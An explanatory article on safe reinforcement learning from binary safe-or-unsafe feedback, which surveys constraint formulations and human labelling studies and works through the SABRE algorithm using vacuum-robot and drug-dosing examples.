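# Safe reinforcement learning with binary safety feedback in high-stakes domains

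## Reinforcement learning and the demand for safety during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Its uses include games, robotics, finance and healthcare. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harm while it pursues reward.

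In one branch of safe reinforcement learning, the agent learns which actions are harmful by querying a binary safety oracle. The oracle, which may be a human expert or a program, labels a possible action in a given situation as either "safe" or "unsafe". This method suits work in which people can recognise danger more easily than they can measure it or write it down as a rule. It matters most where one bad action can injure someone, because an ordinary learning agent has to make mistakes before it can learn from them.

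### A robot learns to vacuum

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a robot learning to vacuum a house. The robot should clean as much as it can in a given time, but it should not roll off the staircase, run over electrical cords or suck up the owner's possessions.

At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which is all the information it has for choosing what to do, for example a camera image and the battery level. It then takes an *action* from a short list, such as driving forward, turning or staying put. The action earns a *reward*, here a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the dirt collected, and leads to a new state. The new state is partly random, since a wheel may slip or a cat may get in the way.

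A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, and its *horizon*, written $H$, is the number of actions in it. If the robot acts once a second and cleans for twenty minutes, $H$ is 1,200. The robot then starts a new episode, perhaps with a different policy.

The standard mathematical model for this is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, the probabilities of the starting states and the horizon. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next, so earlier history adds no information. A camera image alone can fail this condition. If a cord has just passed out of view behind the robot, the state has to include some memory of it.

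The *value* of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it earns in an episode, averaged over chance:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} R(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $R$ is the reward function. The agent knows neither $R$ nor the transition probabilities at the start, so it cannot calculate the best policy directly. Theorists usually require the agent to return, after a reasonable number of episodes, a policy whose value is within a small $\epsilon$ of the best available, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They allow a failure probability of up to $\delta$ because the agent's data may be unrepresentative by chance.

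### Why trial and error causes harm

Under this scheme, the robot gets no warning about stairs. At the top of a staircase, moving forward is just another action with an unknown reward, and a good learner tries such actions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out that without prior knowledge, an agent of the common kind that builds no model of its surroundings learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it, or a similar one, and experiencing the result. They distinguish catastrophic actions that must not happen even once, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, from merely poor ones that are acceptable during learning, such as driving too slowly.

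They tested the point on three Atari games, defining one outcome in each as catastrophic. In Road Runner, for instance, it was losing a life on the first level. Agents that learned without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

Saunders and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy, a heavy penalty for catastrophes. In two of the games, they set the penalty above the largest total reward the agent could earn, so that causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. Catastrophes became much rarer, but their rate did not appear to approach zero. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. As training went on, the agent lost what it had learned about the danger and had to cause more catastrophes to relearn it. A better algorithm than those of 2017 might forget less, but it would still have to cause at least one catastrophe before it could learn from the penalty.

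One way to avoid harm during training is to let the agent make its mistakes in simulation. This works only as far as the simulation is faithful, and Saunders and colleagues doubted that anyone could simulate people well enough, although safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Another way is offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and makes no new trials. Training then endangers nobody, but the finished policy may still be unsafe. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) points out that standard offline methods neither assume that the records are free of unsafe states nor guarantee that the learned policy will avoid them. It also observes that most safe reinforcement learning still depends on visits to unsafe states. Even a "safety critic", which estimates how risky an action is, needs examples of unsafe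 outcomes.

### Average, probable and certain safety

"Safe" can mean several things, and a guarantee of one kind may be worthless to someone who needs another. The most common version starts from a *constrained Markov decision process*. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with a second number attached to each action, a safety cost. The agent maximises reward while the expected total cost stays under a limit $d$:

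$$\max_\pi V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h, a_h)\right] \le d$$

Many versions also discount later costs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the popularity of this form to its convenience. Cost has the same mathematical structure as reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into a single quantity with a suitable weight and then use familiar methods.

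A constraint on expected cost does not distinguish frequent minor accidents from rare severe ones if their average cost is the same. Suppose the cost function assigns 0.01 to a bump against a chair leg and 1 to a fall down the stairs, and the limit on expected cost is 0.01 per episode. A robot that bumps one chair leg every time it cleans meets the limit exactly, and so does a robot that falls down the stairs once in every hundred episodes and otherwise cleans flawlessly. With one episode a day, the second robot will fall between three and four times a year on average, and each fall could injure someone standing at the foot of the stairs.

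An average limit is reasonable for harms that add up and cancel out, such as wear on the brushes, but it is poorly suited to harms where a single violation is irreversible. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. Whether the release is safe depends on the state at that moment, and earlier care can't make up for breaking the glass.

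A stricter demand applies to every step. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, require the cost of each action to stay below a known threshold with high probability. Their agent receives only noisy measurements of the cost, so it estimates a set of plausible cost functions and takes an action only if all of them put its cost below the threshold. The remaining risk is that noise leads the agent to a set that excludes the true cost function.

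The strength of a guarantee of this type depends on whether its probability applies to each step or to a whole episode. If the cleaning robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of an unsafe action at each step, independently of the others, its chance of at least one unsafe action over 1,200 steps is $1 - 0.999^{1200}$, or about 70 per cent. To guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent for the whole episode, a designer would have to hold the risk at each step to about one in 120,000. In the guarantee given by Amani and colleagues, the high probability covers all steps of all episodes together, so the risk does not accumulate in this way.

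Bennett and colleagues make the strongest demand, that every action be safe with certainty. Their algorithm, SABRE, returns a policy with nearly the best reward with high probability, but it guarantees safety with certainty. This mathematical guarantee holds only if the oracle answers correctly and the true boundary between safe and unsafe is among the candidate rules the agent considers. If the owner mistakenly labels the edge of the stairs "safe", the guarantee does not rule out a fall.

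In principle, setting the constrained model's limit to zero ensures safety, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if harm has probability zero. But the guarantees of constrained methods often need some slack. For example, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume in their analysis that the best policy's cost is strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. Wachi and colleagues also note that policies under almost-sure constraints usually earn less reward, because the agent has to avoid everything that might be dangerous.

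### Safe while learning, or only afterwards

The strength of a safety guarantee is separate from when it takes effect. A robot may fall down the stairs two hundred times during training and still end up with a flawless policy. Zhao and colleagues divide the methods in their field by when the guarantee begins. Some methods guarantee safety after convergence, when learning has settled, while others also require every intermediate policy to be safe.

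Much of the work on constrained Markov decision processes belongs to the first group. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) write in *AlwaysSafe* that most agents designed for this model guarantee safety only after the learning phase. The survey by Wachi and colleagues supports this. Of the methods it lists that learn by acting, only one with a limit on expected total cost guarantees safety during training, while most with an almost-sure limit at every step do. An average limit can still hold from the start of training. Wendl and colleagues tolerate poor reward while the agent learns but require it to meet the cost limit in every episode, and they prove that their algorithm does so with high probability.

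An agent can be safe from its first action only if it is given some knowledge beforehand. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) consider a rover exploring Mars and identify two requirements. The agent must start with an action known to be safe, because otherwise it cannot act at all. The environment must also be regular enough that evidence about one location helps the agent judge the next. Amani and colleagues similarly assume a known safe action in every state, and Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious policy prepared in advance.

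Bennett and colleagues assume access to a policy known from the start to be safe, here called the *fallback policy*. For the cleaning robot, it can be as simple as "don't move". In other settings, it might end the episode early or hand control to an expert. This assumption matters because standing still, though harmless in a living room, may be dangerous on a motorway.

### Five requirements

For the cleaning robot, and for other tasks in which people define what counts as dangerous, Bennett and colleagues want a method that meets five requirements:

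1. The agent takes no unsafe action, even during training.
2. It learns the safety rule from feedback on states it has observed, because nobody can easily define danger in advance in terms of raw sensor readings.
3. It asks for as little feedback as possible, since each answer takes up a person's time.
4. The feedback is binary, which people find more natural to give than a number.
5. The agent asks only between episodes, because it may have to act in real time with nobody there to help.

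These requirements conflict. An agent that may neither take risks nor request feedback during an episode must treat every doubtful action as forbidden until the episode ends. If it then requests too little feedback, it will stay in the few parts of the house already known to be safe and clean very little of the rest.

In 2022 Bennett and colleagues found no existing method that provably met all five. They noted that some methods, including those of Simão and colleagues and of Chow, Nachum and colleagues in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), assumed that the safety function was already known. For a robot with a camera, this means assuming that the owner already has a program that can tell from any image which actions are dangerous, but the owner has no such program.

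Other methods, including those of Wachi and Sui and of Amani and colleagues, did learn the safety rule, but from numerical feedback. Such feedback is easy to get when an instrument supplies the numbers, as it might for the steepness of a slope on Mars. But a robot's owner who sees a photograph of a cord on a carpet can immediately say that the robot should avoid it, though they would struggle to put a number on the danger.

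Saunders and colleagues came closer in one respect, because they recorded only whether a human had blocked an action or let it pass. But a person had to watch the agent continuously and intervene before it caused harm. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), human-in-the-loop systems for reinforcement learning on physical robots still generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot and decide when to intervene. Bennett and colleagues write that none of the earlier methods that guaranteed safety during training tried to limit the amount of safety feedback.

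More recent work often relies on an already trusted policy instead of the oracle. Wendl and colleagues derive this policy from recorded data or a simulator. Lim and colleagues build one from an existing controller or from records of safe behaviour. They assume that it stays within safe states, but concede that in practice it has a small probability of leaving them. Where no such controller or record exists, as with the cords and clutter of a particular household, a person still has to specify what is dangerous.

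## What a safe-or-unsafe label tells an agent

In mathematical terms, the binary safety oracle is a function of a state and an action:

$$f^*(s, a) \in \{\text{safe}, \text{unsafe}\}$$

Each question to the oracle is a *query*, and each answer is a *label*. The agent sees only the labels it has collected, not the whole function.

Bennett and colleagues let the agent ask whether an action is safe only between episodes and only for states it has visited. In those states, it can ask about every action, including those it has never taken. For example, a robot that saw the top of the stairs and turned round can ask after the episode whether driving forward would have been safe.

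A drug-dosing example shows how much an agent can learn from such labels. The agent has to choose a dose from 0 to 100 units for a patient who tolerates any dose up to 65, but it is not given this limit. The state is the patient's condition, which for simplicity stays the same, and each dose is an action.

### Labels and other kinds of feedback

The agent might receive several other signals about the same patient:

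| Signal | Example | What the agent learns about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety label | A dose of 80 is unsafe | On which side of the limit 80 falls |
| Numeric cost | A dose of 80 is 15 units too high | The side and the distance |
| Preference | A dose of 70 is safer than 80 | The order of the two, though both are overdoses |
| Reward | A dose of 80 relieves the pain well | Nothing |
| Takeover | A nurse stops the pump as the agent starts to give 80 | That the nurse thought this attempt dangerous |

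A preference compares options without a fixed reference point, so it cannot show that an option is acceptable in itself. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses both preferences and safety judgements, and treats a safety judgement as a comparison with imaginary behaviour that lies exactly on the safety limit.

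Feedback on performance can also be binary, which makes it easy to confuse with a safety label. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes "binary critique", in which a user clicks plus or minus to show whether the agent's last action was satisfactory. A dose of 10 units may be safe but unsatisfactory because it doesn't relieve the pain.

Unlike a label, a human takeover changes what happens next, and its absence is ambiguous. If nobody stops an infusion pump, the dose may be safe or the nurse may not be watching.

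A *shield* checks each proposed action while the agent runs and replaces any it judges unsafe. It can use an oracle to judge them. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) includes a comparison algorithm with such a shield, which queries the oracle about future states and makes the policy choose again if an action would lead to an unsafe state.

Anyone or anything that can answer correctly can serve as the oracle. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) allows for either a human observer or a system that computes the safety cost, and its experiments use a script. A planner with a model of how the system moves can also replace the oracle, as in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*. The planner accepts an action only if it finds a route from the resulting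 state back to the previous one. Another trained model could also supply labels, but the agent would then learn that model's mistakes too.

A program is more useful as a safety oracle when each answer takes a lot of computation. If it could judge any action instantly, the agent could consult it before every move and would have little to learn about safety. Chirra and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a safety check has to account for neighbouring vehicles and pedestrians and may require too much computation to run throughout a detailed simulation.

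### Which rules remain possible

A label on one dose helps the agent judge other doses only if safety follows some pattern. The designer therefore chooses a *safety class* $\mathcal{F}$, a set of candidate rules, and assumes that the true rule is among them. For the drug, a natural class contains one cut-off rule for each $t$ from 0 to 100, under which doses up to $t$ are safe and higher doses are unsafe.

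The doctor now labels doses of 20 and 40 safe and a dose of 90 unsafe. This rules out every cut-off below 40 and every cut-off of 90 or more. The rules that agree with all the labels so far form the *version space*. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labels, each consisting of a state, an action and an answer $c$, the version space is

$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{D}) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : f(s,a) = c \ \text{ for every } (s,a,c) \in \mathcal{D}\}$$

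Every remaining rule classifies doses up to 40 as safe and doses from 90 upwards as unsafe, so the agent knows that 30 is safe although it never asked about that dose. The rules differ between 40 and 90, so the agent doesn't know which doses in that 50-unit range are safe.

The *region of disagreement* for an action consists of the states in which at least two remaining rules give different answers about that action. In the drug example, the patient's state is in the region for a dose of 50 but not for a dose of 30. For a cleaning robot, the region for "drive forward" might contain images of a dark patch that could be a rug or a stairwell. New labels can shrink this region but never enlarge it.

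If the true rule is not in the class, the agent can be confidently wrong. Suppose this patient has seizures on any dose below 10. No cut-off rule can represent this, so an agent that learns that 20 is safe will wrongly conclude that 5 is safe too.

The designer could choose a richer class of rules that also allows for a lower limit, but richer classes generally take more labels to narrow down. The usual measure of richness is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases to which the rules in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1, because a cut-off can label any single dose either safe or unsafe, but no cut-off labels 30 unsafe and 50 safe. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have a VC dimension of 2, because they can give two doses any combination of labels, but none labels 30 and 70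 safe and 50 unsafe.

A class that contains every possible rule for the 101 whole-number doses has a VC dimension of 101, and an agent using it learns nothing about one dose from the label on another. For a finite class, the VC dimension is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{F}|$, because it takes $2^n$ rules to label $n$ cases in every combination. Bennett and colleagues limit their theory to classes with a finite VC dimension, and their bound on the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

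### Numbers can be extrapolated, exact labels cannot

Labels carry much less information than measurements. Suppose an instrument could measure the patient's safety margin, a number that is positive for safe doses and reaches zero at the limit. If the margin falls in a straight line as the dose rises, two exact readings determine the limit. Readings of 45 at a dose of 20 and 25 at a dose of 40 show that the margin falls by 1 per unit, so it reaches zero at 65. The agent has found the limit without trying a dose above 40. Two "safe" labels at the same doses would fit a limit of 41 as well as a limit of 89.

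Bennett and colleagues illustrate this difference with a figure in which the states lie along a line and the safety rule for one action is a *halfspace*, meaning that a single boundary separates safe states from unsafe ones. On the left of the figure, the agent has exact binary labels in two clusters, one safe and one unsafe, and is uncertain about every state between them. On the right, it has noisy numeric readings whose average follows a straight line. The agent can locate the boundary closely by fitting a line to these readings. At 95 per cent confidence, it is uncertain only about a narrow band around the boundary, even though the readings, unlike the labels, contain errors.

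The numbers have this advantage only because the agent knows how the margin changes with dose. If the margin falls faster at higher doses and reaches zero at 55, an agent that extends a straight line through the first two readings will calculate a limit of 65 and give an overdose. The cut-off class requires a weaker assumption, that no dose above the limit is safe.

### Asking about untried actions

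An agent that receives only labels can make up for much of the missing information by choosing its queries well. If it can ask about doses that nobody has given, it can begin in the middle of the doubtful range, at 65. The doctor answers "safe", which leaves the range from 65 to 90. The agent then asks about 77.5, 71.25 and so on, halving the range each time. Six queries reduce it from 50 units to

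$$\frac{50}{2^6} \approx 0.78$$

The agent then knows the limit is between 65 and 65.8. Five of the six queries were about overdoses, but nobody had to give one to get the answer.

If the doctor can instead label only doses that the patient has already received, an agent that accepts no risk will never go above 40, although the patient could safely receive 25 units more. The agent can repeat any dose up to 40, but it already knows those labels. Any higher dose is unsafe according to at least one remaining rule. Smaller steps don't help, because 40.1 is no more certain to be safe than 50.

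The oracle's most valuable ability is judging actions the agent has not tried, but not every method uses it. Chirra and colleagues show the evaluator recordings of what the agent has done, so the agent's examples of danger come from its own unsafe behaviour. In their driving tests, an untrained policy was highly unsafe, which is acceptable in a simulator but would not be on a road.

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, also provide labels only for actions the agent has taken, yet their agent can still learn about new actions. They treat each label as partly random, with a probability that depends on an underlying safety score:

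$$\Pr(\text{label is ``safe''}) = \mu\big(\langle \phi(s,a), w \rangle\big)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a known list of features of the state and action, and $w$ is an unknown list of weights. The known *link function* $\mu$ converts the score into a probability. A common choice is $\mu(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Nearly every answer is "safe" far from the limit, and "unsafe" becomes more frequent closer to it, so the frequency of the answers gives numeric information that a single answer doesn't.

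In the drug example, let the score at dose $d$ be $(65-d)/10$. Doctors would then call a dose of 20 safe about 98.9 per cent of the time and a dose of 40 safe about 92.4 per cent of the time. The agent can convert these frequencies back into scores of 4.5 and 2.5. A straight line through the two scores reaches zero at 65, so the agent can find the limit without any label on a dose above 40. Chen and colleagues use the same conversion to estimate how far a policy is from its safety limits.

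This takes many answers. Even with 1,000 independent answers at each of the two doses, the estimated limit would typically be off by about five units. The agent also needs the right link function and a score that follows a straight line. If every doctor calls both doses safe every time, the agent can't tell from the frequencies where the limit lies. An oracle that never errs therefore makes this extrapolation impossible, and the agent has to ask about untried doses instead.

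### Are binary answers easier to give?

The case for binary feedback also depends on the claim that people can give a "safe" or "unsafe" label more easily and consistently than a number. Bennett and colleagues call binary feedback more natural without citing a study. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto likewise assume that human safety feedback is often binary. *FRESH* (2020), which describes a method for learning from human feedback on states and actions, starts from the same premise.

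Chirra and colleagues cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that people are less consistent with numbers. That paper found it much easier for people to compare two short clips consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. But it did not test safety labels, which are also absolute judgements because they judge one action against a standard.

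In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared the two formats. They recruited 90 crowdworkers to watch clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each movement good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, but the researchers did not tell the workers this.

When shown a clip again, the binary group gave the same answer 76.3 per cent of the time, while the numeric group gave exactly the same score only 25.2 per cent of the time. The numeric rate rises to 77.7 per cent if scores within two points of each other count as a match. Someone clicking at random would repeat a binary answer half the time but land within two points of an earlier score only about 40 per cent of the time, so the scores seem to have been at least as stable as the labels once small changes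 are allowed. Sessions with labels were only slightly shorter, averaging 29 minutes 22 seconds compared with 29 minutes 56 seconds for sessions with scores.

Studies of other tasks also suggest that people mostly make small changes when they repeat a rating. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged some pairs of responses twice on a five-point scale. They repeated their exact rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question, and never changed it by more than one point. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) is less favourable to numerical ratings. Crowdworkers rated the emotional tone of words on a nine-point scale, and the longer they waited before repeating a rating, the more often they changed it. When they did, the average change was 1.27 points.

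Labels have a clearer advantage when several people give feedback, because people use scales differently. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the average numeric rater's pattern of answers differed significantly from those of 84 per cent of the other numeric raters. The average binary rater's pattern differed significantly from those of 58 per cent of the other binary raters. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that, in aesthetic judgements, one rater gave the lowest or highest score in 10 per cent of cases and another did so in 81 per cent.

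A binary question prevents disagreements about what a 3 or a 4 means, but people can still disagree about where to set the threshold. *VideoWeaver* (2026), a study of AI video generation, used binary scores for some measures of quality because evaluators might interpret a finer scale inconsistently. Its three raters were unanimous in only 67 per cent of cases.

A safe-or-unsafe label depends on how much risk the labeller accepts. Two doctors may agree that a dose carries a 1 per cent risk of bleeding and still give it opposite labels, because only one of them finds that risk acceptable. An agent that receives only the labels cannot tell whether the doctors disagree about the size of the risk or about whether it is acceptable. Labels also don't show how close a safe action is to being dangerous. Doses of 20 and 64 units are both safe, but if a pump delivers two units too many, only the 64-unit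 dose becomes an overdose.

Finer feedback can also help an agent learn. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people taught a robot either by choosing the better of two trajectories or by setting a slider between them. People found choosing slightly easier, but the robot learned much better from the slider. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that a robot trained on scores outperformed one trained on binary labels, but only after a filter had corrected for the way people used the scale. However, *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* found that too many rating classes can be a disadvantage, as can too few.

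*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) found little safety benefit from using numeric costs instead of binary labels. Haroon and Fleming trained a filter to pick out safe runs from recorded data on 15 simulated tasks. One version learned from labels showing whether each of 200 runs had exceeded its safety budget, and the other learned from the numeric costs of the same runs. Policies trained to imitate the selected runs were safe on 11 tasks with labels and on 12 with numeric costs, a difference well within the variation between samples.

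Haroon and Fleming explain that a few features of the state are enough to separate safe from unsafe behaviour in these simulations. The recordings also contained unsafe runs, so the filter did not have to extrapolate from safe behaviour alone. In the drug example, numbers help most when that extrapolation is needed. The benchmark's cost function supplied both kinds of feedback, so the experiment did not test how well people give either.

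The case for binary labels is stronger when the alternative is a written rule. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who can see that pushing a box was dangerous but cannot explain that the danger depends on the direction of the push. When even a yes-or-no answer is too difficult, *FRESH* lets the user answer "not sure" and leaves those answers out of training. An agent that must never take an unsafe action would have to avoid any action marked "not sure" until someone could label it.

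Even good evidence that people label consistently would not show that they can judge untried actions accurately. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, crowdworkers watched each movement before rating it, and still changed almost a quarter of their binary answers when they saw the same clip again. A doctor who labels a dose of 65 units for a patient who has never received more than 40 has to predict the effect.

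## SABRE, an algorithm that learns the safety boundary without crossing it

Bennett and colleagues designed SABRE (SAfe Binary-feedback REinforcement learning) to decide where an agent should go and which untried actions it should ask about. The agent can ask only about states it has visited, and it can reach new states only through actions it already knows to be safe. SABRE is a *meta-algorithm* that leaves the training of policies to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the "black-box learner", and decides which reward that learner should pursue and which policies it may use.

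### The naive method

The simplest approach is to let the cleaning robot pursue reward until it reaches a state where the safety of some action is unknown. It then switches to its fallback policy and stands still. After the episode, the owner labels the uncertain actions in that state.

The naive method is as safe as SABRE because the robot takes only actions it knows are safe. But Bennett and colleagues could not prove how quickly the naive method learns or how many labels it needs.

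Learning may be slow because nothing directs the robot towards what it doesn't know. Suppose it already knows the floor of a slightly dusty living room, and a much dirtier kitchen lies beyond a doorway with a cord beside it. On its first trip to the doorway, the robot stops and earns no reward for the rest of the episode. The owner labels what it saw, but the next day the light is different and the robot is unsure again. A learner that maximizes only reward may learn to avoid the doorway and stay in the living room. It will then see few new images of the doorway and may take a very long time to learn that it can enter the kitchen safely.

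The number of queries is hard to limit because existing theory assumes the examples come from a fixed source. A robot that pursues reward keeps changing its policy, and each change can lead it to new kinds of states whose safety is uncertain.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

That theory belongs to *active learning*, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. SABRE builds on CAL, an active learning algorithm named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who published it in 1994. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes CAL's principle as never requesting a label that the learner could deduce from what it already knows.

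CAL receives examples one at a time. If an example lies in the region of disagreement, CAL requests its label and discards every rule that contradicts the answer. Otherwise, all the remaining rules agree on the example, and CAL moves on without requesting the label. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) explains that skipping these labels loses no information, because the true rule is always among those that remain, so any label they all agree on is correct.

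In the drug example, suppose a computer draws doses at random between 0 and 100 units, and a doctor can say whether each would be safe for the patient whose limit is 65. On average, CAL would request labels for about 13 of the first 1,000 doses and about 18 of the first 10,000. Labelling every dose would not narrow down the limit any further.

*The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes this as an exponential improvement in the number of labels. The improvement depends on the problem having a finite disagreement coefficient. CAL is also given its examples, whereas a robot has to travel safely to each state it queries.

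### How SABRE works

SABRE keeps a set of labels, $\mathcal{D}$, which may be empty at first. It runs for $N$ *epochs*, each of which contains $B$ *iterations*:

1. At the start of an epoch, SABRE works out which policies are safe according to every rule in the version space. Only these policies are allowed until the epoch ends.
2. At the start of each iteration, it replaces the real reward with an artificial one. The agent earns 1 for each step at which it is in a state where the safety of at least one action is in doubt, and 0 for every other step.
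3. The black-box learner looks for the allowed policy that earns the most artificial reward.
4. The agent follows the resulting policy for $m$ episodes and records the states it visits.
5. The oracle labels every doubtful action in those states. SABRE adds the labels to $\mathcal{D}$ and returns to step 2 for the next iteration.
6. After the last epoch, the learner optimises the real reward, using only policies that are safe according to every remaining rule. SABRE returns the result as its final policy.

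The set of allowed policies is

$$\Pi(\mathcal{D}) = \bigcap_{f \in \mathcal{V}(\mathcal{D})} \Pi_{\text{safe}}(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{D})$ is the version space, and $\Pi_{\text{safe}}(f)$ contains the fallback policy and every policy that would take only safe actions if $f$ were the true rule. An allowed policy must be in this set for every $f$ in the version space. The true rule is in the version space, so every allowed policy is safe.

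In the first epoch, the cleaning robot has no labels and the rules conflict on nearly everything, so the robot can only stand at its dock and record what it sees. The owner then labels each possible move from there. In the second epoch, the robot may make the moves that the labels have shown to be safe, which lets it see a little more of the house.

The artificial reward draws the robot to the doorway because it now earns reward for being where it is unsure which actions are safe. It drives as close as it safely can to the cord or the stairs, and the owner later labels the moves it could have made from there. Once the robot knows from the labels whether each action at the top of the stairs is safe, it earns nothing for being there and goes to other places where it is unsure. The robot ignores dirt until the final step.

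New labels shrink the region of disagreement with each iteration, but they don't add to the allowed policies until the next epoch. Bennett and colleagues use two loops because their proof needs a fixed set of policies to search. They think a better proof might allow a single loop.

Running SABRE requires a way to check whether an action is in doubt. This is easiest when the rules are linear, meaning that each one classifies an action as safe if a weighted sum of known features of the state and action is at least zero. The check finds the lowest and highest sums that any weights consistent with the labels could give. The action is safe if both sums are at least zero, unsafe if both are negative, and in doubt otherwise. Finding each sum is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

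The designer also has to keep the learner within the allowed policies. Bennett and colleagues suggest putting a software layer between the agent and its environment to replace any action not known to be safe with the fallback policy's action. This layer is a shield that uses the collected labels instead of a live oracle.

### What the remaining doubt can cost

Even after many labels, the agent will be unsure whether some actions are safe, and it must avoid them although they may be both safe and rewarding. The first result in the paper, Lemma 1, bounds how much reward the agent can lose by avoiding them.

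Let $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ be the set of all policies that are safe under the true rule, including those the agent can't yet recognise as safe. The remaining doubt is

$$U(\mathcal{D}) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} \mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_h \in \mathrm{RD}^a(\mathcal{D}) \text{ for some step } h \le H \text{ and action } a\big)$$

$\mathrm{RD}^a(\mathcal{D})$ is the region of disagreement for action $a$, and $s_h$ is the state at step $h$. $\mathbb{P}_\pi$ is the probability when the agent follows policy $\pi$, and "sup" takes the highest value over all safe policies. $U(\mathcal{D})$ is therefore the chance of meeting at least one doubtful state in an episode under the safe policy most likely to meet one.

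The *suboptimality* of a policy $\hat\pi$ relative to a set of policies, written $\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi; \Pi)$, is the value of the best policy in the set minus the value of $\hat\pi$. Lemma 1 says that for every allowed policy $\hat\pi$,

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi; \Pi_{\text{safe}}) \le \text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi; \Pi(\mathcal{D})) + H\,U(\mathcal{D})$$

The proof uses a cautious copy of the best safe policy. The copy acts like the original until it reaches a doubtful state, where it uses the fallback policy. Since it never takes a doubtful action, it is one of the allowed policies. The two policies behave differently only in episodes with a doubtful state, which make up at most a fraction $U(\mathcal{D})$ of the total. In such an episode, the copy earns at most $H$ less than the original, because the reward at each of the $H$ steps is between 0 and 1.

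Lemma 1 is a reason for the agent to reduce doubt deliberately, and it shows how little doubt is acceptable in a long episode. The cleaning robot takes 1,200 actions per episode. If its owner wants a policy within 0.1 of the best possible total, the proof of SABRE's main theorem uses a target for $U(\mathcal{D})$ of at most $0.1/(2 \times 1{,}200)$. At that target, every safe policy meets a doubtful state in at most one episode in 24,000, or about once in 66 years of daily cleaning.

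### The guarantee and its price

Theorem 2, the main result, concerns how good SABRE's final policy is and how much experience and feedback it takes to find. The user chooses an acceptable loss of reward $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. If the assumptions hold, $N = H$, and $B$ and $m$ are large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the final policy satisfies

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi; \Pi_{\text{safe}}) \le \epsilon$$

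The number of episodes is at most

$$n_{\text{sample}} = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^4}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\; d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{\text{VC}} + H\, d_\Pi\, n_{\text{Alg}}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{H^2}, \delta\right)\right)$$

The label complexity also has a bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$n_{\text{label}} = \tilde{O}\left(A\, H^2 \log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}\; d_\Pi\, d_\theta^2\, d_{\text{VC}}\right)$$

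| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\tilde{O}$ | Grows no faster than this, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors |
| $H$ | Number of actions in an episode |
| $A$ | Number of actions to choose from in each state |
| $\epsilon$ | Acceptable loss of total reward per episode |
| $\delta$ | Acceptable probability of failure |
| $d_{\text{VC}}$ | VC dimension, the richness of the safety class |
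| $d_\Pi$ | Policy-cover dimension, roughly how many policies it takes to reach everything |
| $d_\theta$ | Upper limit on the disagreement coefficient, which measures how widely nearly correct rules disagree |
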